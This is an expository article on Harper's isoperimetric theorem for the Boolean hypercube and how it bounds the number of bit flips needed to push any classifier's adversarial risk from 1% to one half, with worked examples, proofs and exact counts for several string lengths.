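# Isoperimetric inequalities on the Boolean hypercube and the number of bit flips that push classification risk to one half

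## What does it mean to push a classifier's risk to one half?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every input, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Research on adversarial examples expanded after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues published pairs of images that look almost identical to people but that neural networks label differently. Researchers proposed defences, and others broke many of them, which raised the mathematical question of whether any classifier can withstand small alterations, however it is trained.

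In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (NeurIPS 2018), Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody studied how many bit flips are enough to raise a classifier's error rate to one half when the inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely. They used an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that gives a lower bound on the boundary of any set of a given size. The oldest such theorem is that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all plane shapes with the same area. The corresponding theorem for bit strings implies that an attacker who flips on the order of √n bits of each string can raise a classifier's error rate from 1% to one half.

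### Strings, errors and flips

The Boolean hypercube {0,1}^n is the set of all 2^n strings of n bits, where two strings are adjacent if they differ in exactly one bit. For n = 3, the strings are the corners of an ordinary cube and the adjacent pairs are its edges. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, which is also the number of bit flips needed to turn one into the other. For example, 0110 and 0011 are at distance 2. The bits can represent answers to n yes-or-no questions about an object, such as whether each of n words occurs in an email.

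Inputs follow the uniform distribution, so every string has probability 2^−n, as if n tosses of a fair coin had produced it. The probability that a random input falls in a set is therefore the fraction of all 2^n strings that the set contains. This fraction is called the measure of the set.

The ground truth c gives the correct label of every string in the hypercube, and the classifier h predicts a label for each. The strings on which they disagree form the error region E = {x : h(x) ≠ c(x)}. The measure of E is the initial risk μ, the classifier's error rate on unaltered strings. Because c labels every string, an altered string has its own correct label, which may differ from the original string's.

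The attacker receives a random string x, flips at most r bits of it, and hands the result x′ to the classifier. The attack succeeds if x′ lies in the error region. Diochnos and colleagues accordingly define the adversarial risk as

Riskᵣ(h, c) = Pr [ some x′ within Hamming distance r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ],

where x is uniformly random. With r = 0 this is the initial risk again. (Rival definitions compare h(x′) with the correct label of the original string, or with the classifier's own earlier answer.)

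A second quantity, the classifier's robustness, is the average number of flips an attacker needs when there is no cap on them. It equals the mean Hamming distance from a random string to the nearest member of E. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had studied the same average for points on spheres, using straight-line distance instead of bit flips. They point out that papers on defences usually estimate a probability for one fixed size of perturbation and call that robustness, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

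The adversarial risk has a simple geometric form. Write Eᵣ for the r-expansion of E, which consists of all strings within Hamming distance r of E, the members of E included. A string x contributes to the adversarial risk exactly when some member of E lies within r flips of it. That is also the condition for x to belong to Eᵣ. Hence

Riskᵣ(h, c) = measure of Eᵣ = |Eᵣ| / 2^n.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) includes this equation in its definition of adversarial risk, so the classifier's architecture, its training data and the meaning of the labels affect that risk only through the set E.

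The expansion Eᵣ₊₁ consists of Eᵣ and its vertex boundary, which is the set of strings outside Eᵣ that are one flip away from it. Each further flip in the attacker's budget therefore raises the risk by exactly the measure of the current vertex boundary. So a lower bound on the boundary of every set of a given size also limits how slowly any classifier's risk can grow.

### A case with four bits

Suppose n = 4, so there are 16 strings. The ground truth labels a string 1 if any of its first three bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The classifier always outputs 1. It is wrong only on the strings in E = {0000, 0001}, so the initial risk is 2/16, or 12.5%.

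A single flip turns 0000 into 1000, 0100, 0010 or 0001, and turns 0001 into 1001, 0101, 0011 or 0000. Together with E, these make eight different strings, those with at most one 1 among the first three bits, so the adversarial risk under one flip is 8/16, or one half. For example, the classifier correctly labels 0100 as 1, but an attacker can flip the second bit to get 0000, which the classifier still labels 1 although its correct label is 0. The attacker can't cause an error on 1100 with one flip, because any single flip leaves at least one 1 among the first three bits.

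The distance from any string to E is here the number of 1s among its first three bits. The robustness is the average of this distance over all 16 strings, which is 1.5. An attacker who can flip at most one bit in each string can raise the risk to one half. Raising it to 100% takes up to three flips for some strings and none for others, with an average of 1.5 per string.

E and every number above stay the same if we exchange the two functions, so that the ground truth is always 1 and the classifier depends on the first three bits. In the exchanged version the flip changes the classifier's answer, whereas in the original it changes the correct label. Both count as successful attacks under the definition of Diochnos and colleagues, because in both the classifier gives the wrong answer for the string it receives after the flip.

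The position of the errors matters as well as their number. A classifier that errs on 0000 and 1111 has the same initial risk, but these points are opposite corners of the hypercube and their neighbourhoods do not overlap.

| Flips per string | Strings in the expansion of {0000, 0001} | Adversarial risk | Strings in the expansion of {0000, 1111} | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12.5% | 2 | 12.5% |
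| 1 | 8 | 50% | 10 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 14 | 87.5% | 16 | 100% |
| 3 | 16 | 100% | 16 | 100% |

Errors take more bit flips to reach when they are clustered than when they are scattered. A bound that holds for every classifier must therefore hold for the clustering that is hardest to reach, which Harper's theorem identifies.

### Why one half is the benchmark

With two labels, a guess made by tossing a fair coin is wrong with probability one half, whatever the correct label is. Altering the input cannot raise that probability, because the toss does not depend on the input. A classifier whose adversarial risk has reached one half is therefore no more accurate under attack than a coin toss. Diochnos and colleagues call its decisions "meaningless" at that point.

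A risk of one half matches a coin flip only when there are two labels. With ten equally plausible labels, a blind guess is wrong nine times out of ten, so a classifier with an adversarial risk of one half still does much better than guessing. The mathematics does not depend on the number of labels, because it deals only with the error region E. Mahloujifar and colleagues also use one half as an intermediate step, splitting the attacker's budget in two. The first part expands the error region from a small measure to more than one half, and the second expands it from there to nearly everything. An attacker with more flips can therefore push the risk well beyond one half.

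If a two-label classifier is wrong on 99% of ordinary inputs, reversing every answer makes it wrong on only 1%. One might ask why the same fix wouldn't work when an attacker has driven the error rate to 99%.

This is because the attack leaves the error region E at measure 1% and only moves most of the incoming strings into it. Reversing the answers makes the classifier right on E and wrong everywhere else, so the new error region has measure 99%. An attacker who learns of the reversal can leave nearly every string unchanged. In the four-bit example, the reversed classifier is wrong on 14 of the 16 strings without any attack, and one flip moves either of the other two into the new error region.

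More refined countermeasures, such as a filter that tries to recognise tampered strings and correct the classifier's answers on them, run into the same difficulty. Filter and classifier together are still a fixed rule from strings to labels, so they form a new classifier with its own error region. If that region has measure 1% or more, the theorem applies to it. A defender who knew E exactly could correct the answers there and nowhere else, but that amounts to knowing the ground truth. In practice, too, attacks adapted to the defence quickly broke most of the mechanisms that researchers had proposed, as *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) observes.

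The defender can always reverse each answer with probability one half, using a fresh coin toss that the attacker cannot foresee. The error rate is then exactly one half under any attack, and also without one.

### The bound, and the classifier it leaves out

Diochnos and colleagues show that if a classifier has an initial risk of 1% and n is large, flipping fewer than 1.17√n bits in each n-bit string is enough to raise the adversarial risk to one half. The constant comes from the normal approximation to coin tossing. For strings of 10,000 bits, the bound is about 117 flips, a little over 1% of the string. For strings of a million bits, it is about 1,170 flips, or roughly 0.12%. The number of flips grows with n, but their share of the string shrinks. If the limit applies to the average over strings instead of to each string, the same number of flips is enough to raise the risk to 100%, so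 1.17√n is also an upper bound on the robustness.

The statement is strong because the same bound holds for every classifier h and every ground truth c on the hypercube, provided that they disagree on at least 1% of the strings. The ground truth may be a simple rule or an arbitrary table of labels. The classifier may be a neural network or a lookup table, and its designer may have known about the attack in advance. The required number of flips never exceeds the bound, and it can be far smaller if the error region is badly arranged.

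The claim guarantees only that, for at least half of all strings, some set of at most 1.17√n flips leads into the error region. It does not specify which flips, and Diochnos and colleagues state that finding them might be computationally infeasible. Their definitions assume an attacker who fully knows h, c and the distribution and has unlimited time.

The attacker can raise the risk only by choosing which bits to flip based on the string. If the attacker picks the positions without looking at the string, x′ is still uniformly random and lands in the error region with probability 1%, as before. A classifier can therefore be very stable under random noise of a given size and still fail half the time when an attacker chooses the same number of flips.

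The theorem requires an initial risk above zero, which excludes a classifier h that agrees with c on every string. The error region of such a classifier is empty, and so is each of its expansions. Its adversarial risk is therefore zero for every r, and its robustness is infinite by convention, since no number of flips leads to an error. An anonymous reviewer, in the reports that NIPS (2018) published alongside the paper, noticed that the submitted proof had omitted this case. The result therefore rules out robust classification of bit strings only for classifiers with a constant rate of error.

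A single error does not remove all of the classifier's protection. Suppose the classifier is wrong on one string out of 2^n, with n odd. Exactly half of all strings lie within (n − 1)/2 flips of that string, so the attacker has to change almost half the bits to bring the risk to one half. The required number of flips falls as the error region grows from this one string to the 1% of strings in the headline result.

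A classifier can make no errors on a large test set and still have a nonzero error rate. Gilmer and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, a task where they could tell from 500 coefficients whether the network was perfect. After training on 50 million points, the network was perfect and had no adversarial examples. After training on one million points, it made no mistakes on 10 million random test points from each sphere, but 325 of the 500 coefficients lay outside the range required for perfect accuracy, and adversarial examples existed. The researchers estimated this network's error rate at about 10^−20, far too low to detect with any test set.

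The exemption also depends on every string having one correct label. Another NIPS reviewer raised the case of noisy labels, where the same input sometimes has one label and sometimes the other. Even the best possible classifier then mislabels some examples, but its adversarial risk is zero under the error-region definition.

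## Which error sets are hardest to reach by flipping bits?

The error regions hardest to reach by flipping bits are those whose expansions are as small as their size allows. Harper identified these regions in 1966. When the number of strings in the region equals the size of a Hamming ball, the hardest region is the ball itself. For sizes between those of two successive balls, it is the smaller ball plus part of the next layer.

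Layer k of the hypercube contains the C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) strings with exactly k ones. The Hamming ball of radius k around 00…0 is the union of layers 0 to k. A ball of the same radius around any other centre is a copy of this one, because flipping the same positions in every string doesn't change the distances between strings. In the email example, a filter whose error region is the ball around 00…0 misjudges exactly the emails that contain at most k of the n words.

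### The simplicial order and Harper's theorem

To cover every size, the theorem uses a ranking of all 2^n strings, the simplicial order. Strings with fewer ones come first. If two strings have the same number of ones, the earlier is the one with a 1 at the first position where they differ. For n = 3 the order is

000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111.

The first m strings form the initial segment of size m. In the three-bit list, the initial segments of sizes 1, 4, 7 and 8 are the balls of radius 0, 1, 2 and 3. The other initial segments are partial balls, each made up of a full ball and the first few strings of the next layer.

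Write N(A) for the 1-expansion of a set A, that is, A together with its vertex boundary. Harper's theorem, as Räty (2018), in *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem*, states it, compares any set A with the initial segment C that has the same number of strings:

|N(A)| ≥ |N(C)|.

The rule for ties affects the size of the vertex boundary. For n = 4, the first eight strings are the ball of radius 1 and the strings 1100, 1010 and 1001, and their vertex boundary has 6 strings. If ties went to the string with a 0 at the first difference, the last three would be 0011, 0101 and 0110, and the boundary would have 7. The lecture notes that Markbreit compiled in *Percolation on Finite Graphs* (2026) use this second rule, so the theorem as stated there fails at n = 4.

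In *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes*, Jiang and Yehudayoff (2018) describe Harper's theorem as a discrete counterpart of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. In that inequality, points follow a normal distribution, and half-spaces have the smallest boundary among sets of equal probability. A Hamming ball resembles a half-space because it consists of the strings on one side of a plane, those whose bits add up to at most k.

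### From one flip to r flips

Harper's inequality covers a single flip. It extends to any number of flips because the 1-expansion of an initial segment is again an initial segment.

To see this, let C contain all strings with fewer than k ones and an initial part L of layer k. Then N(C) contains every string with at most k ones, and every string in layer k + 1 that becomes a member of L when one of its ones is changed to 0. Changing a string's last 1 to 0 gives the earliest string that changing any single 1 can give. A string y in layer k + 1 is therefore in N(C) exactly when changing its last 1 to 0 gives a member of L. If y is in N(C) and z comes before y in layer k + 1, then z with its last 1 changed to 0 comes no later than y with its last 1 changed to 0, so z is also in N(C).

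Now take an error region E and the initial segment C of the same size. By Harper's theorem, E₁ is at least as large as C₁. The initial segment with |E₁| strings therefore contains C₁, and a second application of the theorem shows that E₂ is at least as large as C₂. After r applications,

|Eᵣ| ≥ |Cᵣ|.

Any classifier with an initial risk of |C|/2^n therefore has an adversarial risk of at least |Cᵣ|/2^n. Swapping the first and last bits turns the four-bit error region {0000, 0001} into the initial segment {0000, 1000}, so its expansions of 8, 14 and 16 strings after one, two and three flips are the smallest possible for two errors.

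### Proof by compression

Keevash and Long (2018), in *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube*, know of no proof of Harper's theorem that avoids compression, which replaces a set with simpler sets of the same size without enlarging the boundary. The compression proof below is by induction on the number of bits, n. The theorem is immediate for n = 1, so we assume it holds for strings of n − 1 bits.

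To compress a set A of n-bit strings at position i, we split A by the value of the i-th bit. Deleting that bit leaves two sets of (n − 1)-bit strings: A⁰, from the strings with a 0 at position i, and A¹, from those with a 1. We replace each of these sets with the initial segment of the same size in the simplicial order on n − 1 bits, and call the results B⁰ and B¹. Putting the i-th bit back, as a 0 for strings in B⁰ and a 1 for those in B¹, gives a set B with as many strings as A.

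**Why the expansion does not grow.** A string with a 0 at position i belongs to N(A) if it lies in the expansion of A⁰ within its own half of the hypercube, or if flipping its i-th bit leads to a member of A. The part of N(A) in this half is therefore N(A⁰) ∪ A¹, where N(A⁰) is an expansion among (n − 1)-bit strings. This union is at least as large as the larger of its two parts. By the induction hypothesis, N(A⁰) has at least as many strings as N(B⁰), and A¹ has exactly as many as B¹. So

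|N(A⁰) ∪ A¹| ≥ max(|N(B⁰)|, |B¹|) = |N(B⁰) ∪ B¹|.

The final equality holds because N(B⁰) and B¹ are both initial segments of the same order, so one contains the other. The same argument applies to the half with a 1 at position i, and adding the bounds for the two halves gives |N(B)| ≤ |N(A)|.

For example, the expansion of {000, 111} contains all eight strings. Compressing at the first position leaves 000 unchanged and moves 111 to 100. The resulting set, {000, 100}, has only six strings in its expansion.

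We repeat the compression for all positions until no compression changes the set. Each change moves strings earlier in the simplicial order, which lowers the sum of their ranks, so the process must stop. We call the final set B.

B may still not be an initial segment. In that case, some string x outside B comes before some string y in B. If x and y had the same bit at some position i, they would lie in the same half, and compression at i would have put x into the set before y. So x and y differ at every position, which makes y the complement of x. No string z lies between them in the order, because z would also have to be the complement of x if it were in B, or of y if it were not. Hence B is an initial segment with its second-to-last string missing.

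Two consecutive strings are complementary only in the middle of the order, so B contains exactly half of all strings. Replacing y with x in B gives the initial segment C. For n ≥ 3, every string that x adds to N(C) is already in B or has another neighbour in B, so N(C) is no larger than N(B). For n = 2, both expansions contain all four strings. This completes the induction.

For n = 3, the leftover set is {000, 100, 010, 110}, which is one face of the cube. Its vertex boundary is the other four strings. The ball {000, 100, 010, 001} has only three strings in its boundary, because 111 is two flips from the nearest string in the ball.

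There are 70 sets of four three-bit strings. A set's boundary has fewer than four strings only if some string z outside the set has all three of its neighbours outside too. Then z and its neighbours are the only four strings outside the set, so the set is the ball around the complement of z. There are eight such balls, each with a boundary of three strings. The other 62 sets have a boundary of four.

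### Sizes between two balls

An error region that contains 1% of all strings will rarely have exactly the size of a ball. Its size always has the form

|A| = C(n,0) + … + C(n,k − 1) + λC(n,k), with 0 ≤ λ < 1,

which is a ball of radius k − 1 plus a fraction λ of layer k. By Harper's theorem, the initial segment of this size gives the smallest boundary, so it is enough to bound that one. Let L be its part in layer k.

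The boundary then consists of the rest of layer k, which has (1 − λ)C(n,k) strings, and the upper shadow of L, the strings of layer k + 1 that are one flip away from L. Double counting bounds the size of the shadow from below. Each string in L has n − k zeros, so it has n − k neighbours in the shadow, and each string in the shadow has at most k + 1 neighbours in L. The shadow therefore has at least (n − k)|L|/(k + 1) strings. Since C(n,k + 1)/C(n,k) = (n − k)/(k + 1), the shadow fills at least as large a fraction of layer k + 1 as L fills of layer k. Jiang and Yehudayoff call this the normalised matching property, and Przykucki and Roberts (2019) use it as the local LYM inequality in *Vertex-isoperimetric stability in the hypercube*.

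The shadow therefore has at least λC(n,k + 1) strings, and the vertex boundary of A has at least

C(n,k) + λ(C(n,k + 1) − C(n,k)).

This bound interpolates linearly between the boundary sizes of consecutive balls. For n = 4 and set sizes from 5 to 11, it compares with the exact minimum as follows.

| Strings in the set | λ | Linear bound | Smallest vertex boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (ball of radius 1) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
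| 6 | 1/6 | 5.67 | 7 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 5.33 | 7 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 2/3 | 4.67 | 6 |
| 10 | 5/6 | 4.33 | 5 |
| 11 (ball of radius 2) | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The exact minimum rises and falls irregularly between balls. Keevash and Long mention a result of Frankl, Matsumoto, Ruzsa and Tokushige that the corresponding function for shadows within one layer, suitably rescaled, converges to the Takagi function, which is continuous but has no derivative anywhere.

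The straight line can be very close to the true value when n is large. Let L be the set of all strings in layer k that begin with a 1. Its upper shadow has (n − k)/k times as many strings as L, and double counting gives a lower bound of (n − k)/(k + 1) times as many. The bound is therefore too low by a factor of 1 + 1/k, a difference of 0.02% for the middle layer of 10,000-bit strings.

Adding |A| to the bound on its boundary gives

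|N(A)| ≥ C(n,0) + … + C(n,k) + λC(n,k + 1).

The radius has grown by one and the fraction λ is unchanged. After r flips, the expansion contains at least as many strings as a ball of radius k − 1 + r plus a fraction λ of layer k + r. An error region of any size therefore grows at least as fast as this interpolated ball, which is the form of the inequality required for the classifier result. Diochnos and colleagues credit the inequality to both Nigmatullin (1967) and Harper.

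### Vertex boundary and edge boundary

The edge boundary of a set is the number of adjacent pairs with one string inside the set and the other outside. Harper also proved an isoperimetric inequality for this quantity, which Markbreit's notes give as

edge boundary of A ≥ |A|(n − log₂|A|).

Subcubes reach this bound exactly. A subcube is the set of all strings with fixed values at certain positions, such as the 2^(n − 1) strings that begin with a 0. Each string in a subcube has one neighbour outside it for each fixed position.

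The two boundaries are smallest for different shapes. For n = 101, the strings that begin with a 0 and the ball of radius 50 each make up half of the hypercube.

| | Strings that begin with 0 | Ball of radius 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex boundary, as a share of all strings | 50% | 7.9% |
| Edge boundary, divided by 2^n | 0.50 | 4.02 |

If the error region is the subcube, an attacker can move every string outside it into it by flipping the first bit, so one flip raises the risk from 50% to 100%. If it is the ball, one flip raises the risk to only 57.9%. The ball has eight times as many edges leading into it, but they come from comparatively few strings. Each of those strings has 51 different flips that lead into the ball, and the attacker needs only one, so the other 50 don't increase the risk.

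The effect of random noise depends on the number of edges between the error region and the rest of the hypercube. If we pick a string and a bit to flip at random, the flip moves the string from outside the error region to inside it with a probability of 0.5% for the subcube and 4.0% for the ball. In this example, the ball is more exposed to random flips than the subcube, even though it best resists a deliberately chosen flip.

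### An inequality between the two

Another way to measure the boundary of A is to average √h over all 2^n strings, where h(x) is the number of single flips that take x out of A, or 0 if x is already outside A. The average of h itself is the edge boundary divided by 2^n. Counting every positive h as 1 instead gives the measure of the inner boundary, the strings of A that have a neighbour outside. The average of √h lies between these two. Chen, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Discrete Isoperimetric Inequalities via Curvature*, note that the square root reduces the weight of strings with many exits from A, which makes the measure effective for sets such as balls that contain half the hypercube.

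In February 2026, Durcik, Ivanisvili and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp isoperimetric inequalities on the Hamming cube II*, proved that every set A of measure a ≤ 1/2 satisfies

average of √h ≥ a√(log₂(1/a)).

Equality holds for subcubes. If a subcube fixes d positions, then a = 2^−d and every member has d exits, so both sides equal 2^−d √d. Talagrand began the study of this average with a weaker lower bound. Before the sharp inequality was proved for the exponent 1/2, earlier papers proved it for exponents from about 0.585 upwards, and then from 0.50057 upwards. The proof at 1/2 reduces the problem to an inequality in two real variables, which was verified partly by computer with rigorous error bounds.

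When β is below 1/2, balls rule out any positive lower bound on the average of h^β that is independent of n. In a ball that contains half of all strings, the members with exits make up about 0.8/√n of the hypercube, and each has about n/2 exits. The average of h^β is then of order n^(β − 1/2), which tends to zero as n grows. At β = 1/2 the powers of n cancel. For n = 101, the average of √h is 0.50 for the subcube and 0.56 for the ball, so the two shapes are nearly equal by this measure, although they differ greatly in the table.

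The new inequality adds a limit on how small both boundaries can be at once. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the average of √h is at most the measure of the inner boundary times the average of h. Hence

(measure of the inner boundary) × (edge boundary / 2^n) ≥ a² log₂(1/a).

For sets of measure one half, the right-hand side is 1/4. The subcube attains this value with 0.5 × 0.5, while the ball in the table gives 0.079 × 4.02, or about 0.32. A set can therefore have a thin inner boundary only if many edges cross it. Durcik and colleagues also settle a conjecture of Kahn and Park. Their result implies that if a buffer separates half of the hypercube from the rest, with no edge between the two sides, the buffer must contain at least 1/(2√n) of all strings.

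Harper's theorem still gives a stronger bound when an attacker flips a single bit. It shows that the boundary of a set of measure one half has measure at least about 0.8/√n, while the constant in the buffer result is 0.5.

### Must a nearly optimal error region be a ball?

Räty records as well known that among sets the same size as a Hamming ball, only balls have the smallest vertex boundary. At other sizes, several shapes can tie. One example is a ball without its centre. One flip from any of the centre's neighbours reaches the centre, so after one flip the set's expansions are the same as those of the full ball. A classifier whose errors fill a ball except for its centre is therefore as robust as any classifier with the same error rate.

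Two balls of the same radius give another tie. Their union has the same size whether their centres are one or two flips apart, and this remains true after every further expansion. In the four-bit case, the expansions of {0000, 0011} are as large as those of {0000, 0001}.

Räty also proves that a set with the smallest possible 1-expansion for its size has the smallest possible r-expansion for every r. So if an error region is the hardest of its size to reach with one flip, it is also the hardest to reach with any number of flips. If the set's complement has minimal expansions too, the set must lie between two balls with the same centre whose radii differ by 2.

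Exact minimisers are a narrow class, and stability theorems address whether a nearly optimal error region can look quite different. Przykucki and Roberts show that if a set of C(n,k) strings has a nearly minimal neighbourhood, almost all its members must be at distance k from a single string. Their theorem requires k ≤ log n/(3 log log n), which is below 2 even for strings of a million bits. A set this small is a vanishing fraction of the hypercube, so the theorem does not apply to an error rate of 1%.

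Keevash and Long cover sets of constant measure. Let A have the size of a ball, and let δ be a number between 0 and 1. If the vertex boundary of A is at most 1 + δ/(1000n) times the minimum, then A differs from some ball in few strings. For balls of constant measure, they number at most δ times roughly half of the ball's outermost layer. A second theorem extends the result to other sizes, comparing sets with balls and two kinds of partial ball. The proof compresses the set gradually and then traces the compressions backwards, using the small boundary to track the set's structure at each stage.

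A small departure from the ball can enlarge the boundary. For n = 5, the ball of radius 2 has 16 strings and a boundary of 10. Swapping any one string in the ball for one outside it gives a boundary of at least 12.

An error region that is almost as hard to reach as possible must therefore resemble a ball, but "almost" is strict here. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires a boundary within one part in 100 million of the minimum. This condition can't be weakened, except in the constant 1/1000. Keevash and Long's counterexample is the majority vote among all but two of the bits. For n = 3 this is the face of the cube at which compression stopped. For n = 101 its boundary is only 1% above the minimum, but it differs from every ball on at least 4% of all strings. It agrees with the majority vote among all 101 bits, which is a ball, on the other 96%.

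## How many flips raise the risk from 1% to one half?

An attacker needs at most 37 flips per string to raise the risk from 1% to one half when the strings have 1,000 bits, and about 1.163√n flips when the string length n is large. Both figures come from comparing the error region with an interpolated ball of the same size, meaning a full Hamming ball plus a fraction of the next layer. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) gives the result as O(√n), which omits the constant factor. The constant matters at realistic lengths, because 37 flips change 3.7% of a 1,000-bit string, while a constant ten times as large would mean changing more than a third of it.

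### The ball-size function

Diochnos and colleagues write BSize(k, λ) for the fraction of the hypercube that an interpolated ball fills:

BSize(k, λ) = 2^−n · [C(n,0) + … + C(n,k − 1) + λC(n,k)], with 0 ≤ λ < 1.

Here k is the number of complete layers, so a ball of radius ρ fills BSize(ρ + 1, 0). As λ rises towards 1, layer k fills up, and then k increases by one and λ starts again from 0. BSize grows throughout, so every initial risk μ between 0 and 1 belongs to exactly one pair (k, λ). If μ = BSize(k, λ), then for every number of flips r

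Riskᵣ(h, c) ≥ BSize(k + r, λ).

In the four-bit case, the error region {0000, 0001} consists of layer 0 and a quarter of layer 1, so k = 1 and λ = 1/4. The theorem guarantees that the region expands to at least 5 + 6/4 = 6.5 of the 16 strings after one flip and at least 11 + 4/4 = 12 after two. The actual sizes are 8 and 14.

The proof is by induction on r. For r = 0 both sides equal μ. Suppose the inequality holds after r flips, and let (k′, λ′) be the pair for which BSize(k′, λ′) equals the measure of Eᵣ. By the bound on the vertex boundary, Eᵣ₊₁ has measure at least BSize(k′ + 1, λ′). We need to show that this is at least BSize(k + r + 1, λ). Since Eᵣ has measure at least BSize(k + r, λ), we know that k′ ≥ k + r. If k′ = k + r, then λ′ ≥ λ and the bound follows immediately. If k′ is larger, BSize(k′ + 1, λ′) includes all of layer k + r + 1, while BSize(k + r + 1, λ) includes only the fraction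 λ of it. In both cases the inequality holds after r + 1 flips.

This argument requires the guaranteed expansion to grow with the size of the set, but the boundary alone can shrink as the set grows. For n = 4, the ball of 5 strings has 6 strings in its boundary and the ball of 11 strings has only 4, but together with their boundaries they have 11 and 15. Diochnos and colleagues do not address this in their printed proof. They apply the boundary bound to Eᵣ as if Eᵣ had exactly the measure BSize(k + r, λ), although Eᵣ may be larger and may then have a smaller boundary. Adding the set to its boundary before making the comparison fixes the proof.

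### An exact count for 1,000 bits

Let S be the number of ones in a random string. It has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, so

BSize(k, λ) = Pr[S ≤ k − 1] + λ Pr[S = k].

For n = 1,000, the ball of radius 462 contains 0.883% of all strings and the ball of radius 463 contains 1.046%. An error region of measure 1% is therefore as large as the smaller ball plus about 72% of layer 463, so k = 463 and λ ≈ 0.72.

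After 37 flips, the guaranteed region consists of layers 0 to 499 and 72% of layer 500. As many strings have more than 500 ones as have fewer, so layers 0 to 499 and half of layer 500 make up exactly half of the hypercube. Layer 500 contains 2.5% of all strings, and the extra 22% of it brings the total to 50.5%. After 36 flips, the guaranteed region ends within layer 499 and contains 48.0% of all strings.

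| Flips per string, n = 1,000 | Guaranteed adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 14.4% |
| 30 | 33.4% |
| 36 | 48.0% |
| 37 | 50.5% |
| 50 | 79.8% |
| 74 | 99.1% |

The first ten flips add only 3.5 percentage points of risk, because the layers near the surface of a 1% ball are small. Around the middle of the hypercube, each flip adds about 2.5 points. A defender who tested the classifier against only a few flips could therefore underestimate how quickly the risk rises with more.

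The same calculation for n = 10,000 gives k = 4,884 and λ ≈ 0.18, and the guaranteed risk passes one half at 117 flips. For n = 100,000, it gives k = 49,632 and λ ≈ 0.67, and the guaranteed risk passes one half at 368 flips.

### The limit for long strings

The central limit theorem gives a formula that approximates these sums. S has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, and for large n its distribution is close to normal. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For any fixed number a, BSize(n/2 + a√n, λ) tends to Φ(2a). The fraction λ doesn't affect the limit because no single layer contains more than about 0.8/√n of all strings.

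An initial risk μ therefore corresponds to k ≈ n/2 + Φ⁻¹(μ)√n/2. To reach a risk μ′, the attacker has to bring k + r up to about n/2 + Φ⁻¹(μ′)√n/2. Subtracting gives

r ≈ √n · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)) / 2.

For μ = 1% and μ′ = 1/2, Φ⁻¹(μ) ≈ −2.326 and Φ⁻¹(μ′) = 0, so r ≈ 1.163√n. Diochnos and colleagues round this up to 1.17√n.

The same value of Φ⁻¹ appears in the Gaussian version of the problem. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) considers images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each coordinate. If the classifier errs on a fraction μ < 1/2 of the noisy images, the median straight-line distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the errors form a half-space. With σ = 1/2, the standard deviation of a random bit, the bound at μ = 1% is 1.163 for every n.

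The factor √n appears when we measure the attack in flips. The shortest path to the half-space where the coordinates sum to at most k lowers all coordinates equally. Moving a distance t along this path lowers each coordinate by t/√n and their sum by t√n. Changing a 1 to a 0 lowers the sum by one, so the same change in the sum takes t√n flips.

The attack is small compared with a random change of input. In an example from Ford and colleagues, a linear classifier errs on 1% of images with noise of σ = 0.1, and its nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 from the clean image. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical noisy image is at a distance of 5.54, more than 20 times as far. On the hypercube, a random string differs from a 10,000-bit input in about 5,000 bits, while the attacker flips 117.

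### A bound for every length

A limit does not guarantee anything for a particular n. Diochnos and colleagues therefore also derive a bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which for n fair coin tosses reads

Pr[S ≤ n/2 − t] ≤ e^(−2t²/n).

Since λ is less than 1, the initial risk μ is smaller than Pr[S ≤ k]. If k is below n/2, we set t = n/2 − k, and the inequality gives μ < e^(−2t²/n). Solving for t gives t < √(n ln(1/μ)/2). So with

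r = √(n ln(1/μ)/2)

flips, rounded up to a whole number, k + r exceeds n/2 and the guaranteed risk is at least one half. For μ = 1% this is 1.52√n.

| Bits | Exact count | Normal limit | Hoeffding bound | Exact count as a share of the string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 | 36.8 | 48 | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 117 | 116.3 | 152 | 1.17% |
| 100,000 | 368 | 367.8 | 480 | 0.37% |

The normal limit is within one flip of the exact count at all three lengths. Each tenfold increase in length multiplies the count by about √10 ≈ 3.16 and divides the fraction of bits the attacker flips by the same factor.

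Hoeffding's bound on the number of flips is about 30% too high at every length, because it overstates the probability of a large shortfall of heads. If x is the shortfall in standard deviations, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a shortfall of at least x by e^(−x²/2). At x = 2.326 the true probability is close to 1%, but the bound is 6.7%. The bound doesn't fall to 1% until x = 3.035, which is 30% larger. The true probability there is about 0.12%, so an attacker who relies on Hoeffding's inequality allows enough flips for an error region about one eighth as large as the real one.

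Pinelis (2010), in *An asymptotically Gaussian bound on the Rademacher tails*, traces the loss to the method of proof. Inequalities of this kind are proved by bounding the average of e^(tS) and then choosing the best t. Even for a normal variable, this method gives a bound of e^(−x²/2), while the true tail is of order e^(−x²/2)/x. Pinelis also quotes the statistician Efron, who judged Hoeffding's bound "not sharp enough to be useful in practice".

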